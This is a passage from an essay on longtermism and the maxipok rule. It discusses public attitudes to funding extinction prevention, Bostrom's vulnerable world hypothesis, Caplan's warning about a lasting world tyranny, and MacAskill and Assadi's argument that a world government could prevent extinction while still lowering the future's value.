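| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very long and good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences. The rise from 23% to 50% suggests that many people hold a mild form of longtermism once reminded of what is at stake. The 77% is less useful to a campaigner because it came from a version that described a future without war or sadness, which a campaigner can't promise voters. That version also told people that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, which Beckstead doesn't take for granted, while the reminder said only that humanity could recover.

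Judging one outcome to be worse than another also doesn't show how much someone would pay to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk of extinction. The median answer was 11%. In the United States, that share would be about $10,000 per person per year, 2,000 times Shulman and Thornley's $5. But when another group ranked eight issues for society, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

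Persuasion didn't change these priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction at which they thought preventing it should become society's top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more willing to put it ahead of schools or hospitals. In another, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh probabilities against stakes had no effect on priorities. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. That is discouraging for a plan that relies on changing them, but the training was very short. Shulman and Thornley point out that environmentalism grew from a fringe movement into a major cause over six decades.

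Participants in these studies did not have to pay anything, and none of the questions was about refuges. An agency that wanted to know what Americans would actually pay for a pure longtermist good would have to ask them about a specific good at a stated price.

### Measures with other benefits

Another way to fund protection against extinction is to choose measures that people want anyway. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, agrees that the far future matters enormously but doubts that this argument will motivate many people. He cites a study in which people discounted future lives at 8% a year, which makes saving one life today worth as much as saving about 2,200 a century from now.

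Baum went through the main hazards and looked for two kinds of motive for reducing them. One is that the catastrophe could happen soon, which is true of almost all of them, with a few exceptions such as the gradual warming of the Sun. The other is what he calls co-benefits, or gains unrelated to catastrophe. Energy-efficient buildings save their owners money as well as reducing emissions, and peace is good for economic growth. A better public health system helps with every outbreak, so a government can pay for it without first settling how deadly the worst pandemic could be. Baum also suggests adding protective measures to things people already do, such as including storm surges in a town's ordinary planning.

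He concludes that such measures could remove a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority", but he leaves the calculation to future research. He also lists actions that perhaps only benefits to the far future could justify, including giving up a promising technology, permanently blockading island countries to keep diseases out, drilling into supervolcanoes to release their heat, and building refuges that need nothing from the Earth's surface. Unlike a seed store, a permanent blockade would protect millions of people alive now, but they would probably refuse to make the sacrifices it required.

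The philosopher Peter Singer reached a similar view in a 2021 column for Project Syndicate. He worries that concern for the species can make present problems seem almost insignificant and excuse almost any means of ensuring survival. He notes that Marx never imagined that a regime governing in his name would terrorize its people. Singer therefore wants people working to prevent extinction to favour means that also help present and near-future people. He thinks helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve humanity's prospects, and would be worth doing even if it didn't.

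The second half of that claim is much easier to accept than the first. Baum looks for ways of reducing the hazards that also do some good today, whereas Singer starts with doing good and supposes that this reduces the hazards. Education may lead to wiser governments, but it also trains the people who could build engineered diseases. Masks and secure laboratories protect a country from those diseases better than schools do, and they also help people now.

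### At the back of the queue

Governments don't yet fund even the measures that pass a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley report that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and that Congress dropped $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention from a spending bill that became law in 2022, after COVID-19 had killed over a million Americans. Leigh attributes the neglect partly to politics, because a government that prevents a disaster has nothing to show for it. If officials won't fund wastewater tests that would protect current voters, they are unlikely to build refuges to protect distant generations.

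For now, a donor who cares only about existential risk may therefore do better by lobbying for the broad programme than by building a refuge. Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 1% chance of persuading Congress to adopt the $400 billion programme. On average, the campaign would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. The hypothetical refuge lowered existential risk by 0.01 points for $1 billion, or 0.0001 points for each $10 million. The campaign is the better choice if more than one in ten of the catastrophes it prevents would have been existential. Once governments had adopted the programme, the donor could do more by funding refuges, which would still be short of money.

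Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists may try to persuade citizens to care more about the far future, but shouldn't press governments to spend more than cost-benefit analysis and citizens' altruism would support, even in private and even after governments have funded everything that passes cost-benefit analysis. Otherwise, people might reasonably fear what longtermists would do with power and shut them out, which would be worse for both present and future generations. This limit is easy to respect while governments spend so little. It would become hard for a follower of maxipok in a government that had funded everything that passed cost-benefit analysis, because voters would refuse to fund the remaining ways to lower existential risk.

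## A world government that prevents extinction at a cost

Voters can remove a government that asks too much of them for the sake of distant generations, but they might never be able to remove a world government strong enough to stop anybody from ending humanity. Its faults could therefore last as long as humanity does.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, and that a technology can't be uninvented.

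Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If the easy method had worked, secrecy would have failed because physics students would have rediscovered it, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a population of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

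Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

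He sees two general remedies. One is policing that can intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of the world's output. The other is global governance strong enough to overrule states. Cameras can't stop two governments from attacking each other if whoever strikes first wins. And if one person with a germ could kill billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everybody, so that case needs both remedies.

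A surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might come with only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore doubts that governments can safely wait to build the system until they see the danger. Even then they might not act, since they feared nuclear annihilation for decades during the Cold War and still kept most of their weapons.

Bostrom's argument covers far more than extinction. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. He chose that threshold because even people who distrust surveillance might accept it to prevent disasters on that scale. A world government that worked as he describes would therefore reduce catastrophic risk in general.

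Less drastic defences might be enough for some black balls. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom's argument, notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also work against a biological one. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better air filters. But each measure protects against only some of the possible inventions. A respirator, for example, would not protect people from a homemade nuclear bomb.

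### Caplan's warning about lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan had already warned against world government in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked why twentieth-century totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the worst of totalitarian rule ended after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

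A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by closing its borders. But it then stops learning from other countries, and eventually falls so far behind that they can overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would not face this tradeoff, because its officials would have no freer country to envy and no rival to fear. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government would have no other country to move to.

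Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses. They also don't show that unification would cause the whole difference, because whatever drove countries to unite might itself make totalitarianism more likely.

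Caplan considers the global governance in Bostrom's remedy more dangerous than the surveillance. Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat to their power even without modern surveillance, so he doubts that better surveillance would have made their regimes last much longer. He thinks the threat to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises to the top. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could screen out sceptics, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

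Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger is that it would decay later, when no free countries remained outside it. In his paper, Bostrom concedes that even an unused surveillance system would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks several independent bodies might have to approve any use of it. He also thinks a system built carefully in calm times could prevent a much worse one from being built in a panic.

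*Stable totalitarianism*, a review for people choosing careers, notes that a lasting tyranny would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and considers this whole path unlikely. A world government would shorten the path, because a would-be dictator could capture an existing institution instead of conquering other countries.

Caplan accepts that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he doubts that humanity is doomed. He wrote in Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only hazard in the book that gave him pause. A reader who shares Snyder-Beattie's fears about engineered diseases could accept Caplan's account of tyranny and still want a world government.

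Caplan's warning matters under maxipok if some of these tyrannies would never end. By Bostrom's reckoning, a thousand-year tyranny that left no permanent damage would be a trivial delay. Suppose a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but raises the chance of a lasting tyranny from 0.1% to 25%, and one such tyranny in ten is permanent. The government then adds about 2.5 percentage points of existential risk and removes only one, so a follower of maxipok should oppose it.

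### One per cent against five

*Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a case in which maxipok gives the opposite answer. In this case, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. If governments do nothing, there is a 1% chance that somebody will do so this century. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at every later time.

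To compare the two effects, they split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing useful, and K the expected value of the future if there is no such catastrophe. P′ and K′ are the same quantities if one takes the action. With an existential catastrophe counted as zero, the action's value is

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

MacAskill and Assadi call the first part the action's existential impact. It is the value the action adds by making an existential catastrophe less likely. The second part, the trajectory impact, is the value the action adds by improving the future if no such catastrophe occurs.

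In the example, set K to 1 and ignore all other risks. P is 0.99, P′ is 1, and K′ is 0.95. The value of forming the government is

(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

The world would lose 4% of the value of its future. Under maxipok, the government is still the right choice, because the only criterion is whether P′ is larger than P.

The government would be worthwhile if it removed more than five percentage points of risk. Removing the 3.3% risk that Ord estimates for engineered pandemics would not be enough. But if the government could somehow remove all of the one-in-six total risk he estimates, it would raise the expected value of the future from 0.83 to 0.95, and even people who hated living under it should want it.

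This result holds even if the future isn't vast. If the government made the lives of people now alive 5% worse, they would be giving up 5% of the value of their remaining lives to avoid a 1% chance of losing all of it. But the result depends on the harm lasting as long as the benefit. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it and the government falls after a thousand, the loss is 5% of a millionth of the future's value, which is tiny compared with the gain from a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of having that future.

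Beckstead (2013) had already argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's argument from the size of the future shows that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but that many actions besides reducing existential risk may affect that potential. The world government example shows that these effects can be harmful, and large enough to make a measure bad overall even if it prevents extinction as intended.

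### What would rescue maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi reject Dichotomy, the premise that the future will be either very good or nearly worthless whatever we do. If Dichotomy were true, a future could never be merely 5% worse, and maxipok would still be good advice. Bostrom had suggested something like this himself, writing that the concept of existential risk is less useful if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good.

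The first of three defences that MacAskill and Assadi examine is that every civilization above some moral threshold may eventually converge on the best way to live, much as a planet's gravity captures any object that comes close enough. The world government would then lose its authoritarian streak. They reply that an immortal dictator who controls everything might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

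A more careful version of this defence holds that people soon run out of selfish uses for money, so in a very rich future even those with a weak wish to do good would spend most of their resources on it. But some selfish wants have no natural limit, such as living as long as possible or collecting galaxies. People may also spend their wealth on mistaken moral aims, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

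The second defence is that there is a limit to how good the future can be. If a hundred billion people were free, healthy and wonderfully happy in a world without war, hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% chance of extinction in exchange for a 0.1% chance of something even better. If that society is already close to the best possible, most futures in which humanity survives might be too, and a 5% loss of resources or freedom would barely matter.

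For this to work, the ceiling must be low enough for most futures to come close to it, but high enough that the present world doesn't, or there would be little left to gain by surviving. MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that badness has a similar limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If one happy solar system is nearly as good as the future can get, while suffering adds up without limit, then even a one in 10^22 chance of filling them all with suffering could outweigh everything good. A person who believed this might want humanity to die out, which is contrary to maxipok.

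The third defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly any other likely use, perhaps more than a thousand times better. If so, a civilization that doesn't find this use and devote itself to it has a future with almost no value compared with one that does, however pleasant it seems to its members. The world government would therefore matter only if it changed whether civilization found the best use and devoted itself to it.

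The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived light, sound and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the third defence, but they think it fails to establish Dichotomy even if its premise is true, because different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If those who know the best use of resources control a tenth of them, the future is worth about a tenth of the maximum, and if they control half, about half. One critic of the paper replies that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, leaving a total that is hard to influence. This depends on the groups' values being largely independent, and a world government that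 shaped all the groups before they left Earth would make their values less independent.

They also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth range of futures should, on average, expect a range. They admit that Dichotomy would still dominate the average if the stakes were far higher on the theories that support it. But they think that reasoning this way gives too much weight to whichever theory has the highest stakes.

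### Would the damage last?

One can reject Dichotomy and still defend a narrow focus on extinction by arguing that the effects of everything else eventually fade. Even a world government might fall, as empires have. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument would justify maximizing the chance that some civilization descended from ours survives, which is a different rule from maxipok. That rule would give no weight to permanent tyranny, since on this view no tyranny can be permanent. It wouldn't even support work to prevent an AI takeover, because an AI civilization that replaced humanity would also be descended from ours.

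They think some lasting arrangement of values or power is at least as likely this century as extinction. AI as capable as people could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could store copies of itself and check that their goals hadn't changed. Distant star systems might also be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first would keep them. But an AI enforcing a constitution would keep learning about the world, and what it learned could change how it understood the constitution's words.

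A dictator doesn't need such technology at the start. A dictator who rules for ten years might find a way to rule for another twenty, and advanced AI might arrive in that time. So a world government could do permanent damage even if its founders had no way to make their rule permanent.

### Replies to the example

One reply is that permanent bad institutions already count as existential catastrophes if the loss of potential is drastic. *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi's summary of their paper, describes a drastic loss as one that leaves the future roughly as bad as extinction would. Critics suspect that most permanent arrangements that took humanity off the best path would eliminate more than nine-tenths of the future's value, in which case maxipok would already imply that we should avoid them.

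Whether this reply works depends on how the expected 5% loss comes about. A certain loss of 5% has the same expected value as a 1 in 18 chance of losing 90%, but only the second adds to existential risk. The table compares these two versions of the world government with a third that lasts a thousand years in a billion-year future.

| Choice | Existential risk | Expected value of the future | Does maxipok favour the government? |
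|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 1% | 0.99 | – |
| Government with a certain, permanent loss of 5% | 0% | 0.95 | Yes, wrongly |
| Government with a 1 in 18 chance of a permanent loss of 90% | 5.6% | 0.95 | No, rightly |
| Government with a 5% loss for a thousand years | 0% | almost 1 | Yes, rightly |

Caplan's fear of a world government that decays into tyranny resembles the case in the third row, which maxipok handles correctly. Maxipok goes wrong in the second row, where the damage is mild, certain and permanent. The critics would say that such cases are rare. They may be right, but they have no more evidence than MacAskill and Assadi do about how possible futures are distributed.

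Another reply is that the paper refutes a stronger claim than Bostrom made. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi replace it with the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action close to the best overall must also be almost as close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in risk. A single important exception would refute this claim, but a rule of thumb can have exceptions and still be worth using if it gives better advice than the rules people would otherwise follow.

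The critics add that the paper doesn't show its advice would work better in practice. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, including the rights of digital beings and the ownership of space. Such work requires a view about which values and institutions are better, which makes conflict more likely. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid human extinction, but they are much less likely to agree on how to govern the world permanently.

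Some of the paper's proposals avoid that problem by keeping decisions reversible. For example, major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them. A world government with a 20-year charter could protect people from terrorists while countries looked for a better defence, such as masks and clean buildings that made the weapons far less deadly. But the expiry date would be hard to enforce against an institution designed to overrule every state.

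### Side effects of protecting the species

Some of the earlier measures for preventing extinction could also create existential risks. Rockets that can deflect comets could also aim them at the Earth, and Baum's substitutes for nuclear weapons might have revived biological warfare. Someone following maxipok could weigh those risks against the benefits, but couldn't do the same if a measure made the surviving civilization permanently a little less free, because that loss doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. The objection is much weaker for a stockpile of respirators or a search for asteroids, which would leave people about as free as before.

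MacAskill and Assadi's example is of little use for judging survivable catastrophes, since the only disaster in it kills everyone. Their formula also gives almost no weight to the deaths in such a catastrophe if humanity fully recovers within a few centuries. Someone who replaced maxipok with this formula could be just as indifferent as before to a plague that killed a billion people.

The formula includes the damage if the recovered world is worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a survivable catastrophe, after which humanity always rebuilds, but under harsher governments that permanently make the future 10% less valuable. The expected loss is 5% × 10%, or 0.5% of the future's value, the same as the loss from half a percentage point of existential risk. Beckstead feared political damage of this kind, and someone following maxipok would ignore it unless it were drastic. So a person who rejects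 Dichotomy has an extra reason to prevent survivable catastrophes, even if q is zero.

Deaths among people now alive could also change whether the government is worth accepting. Removing a 1% chance of extinction saves an expected 80 million of them. If a 5% loss in the value of everyone's life is as bad as losing 5% of those lives, the government does as much harm as 400 million deaths, and people now alive should refuse it. But in a vulnerable world like the one Bostrom describes, an attack that kills 15% of humanity is close to certain without such a government. Preventing that attack would save about 1.2 billion people, three times as many as the 400 million, even if there were no risk of extinction.
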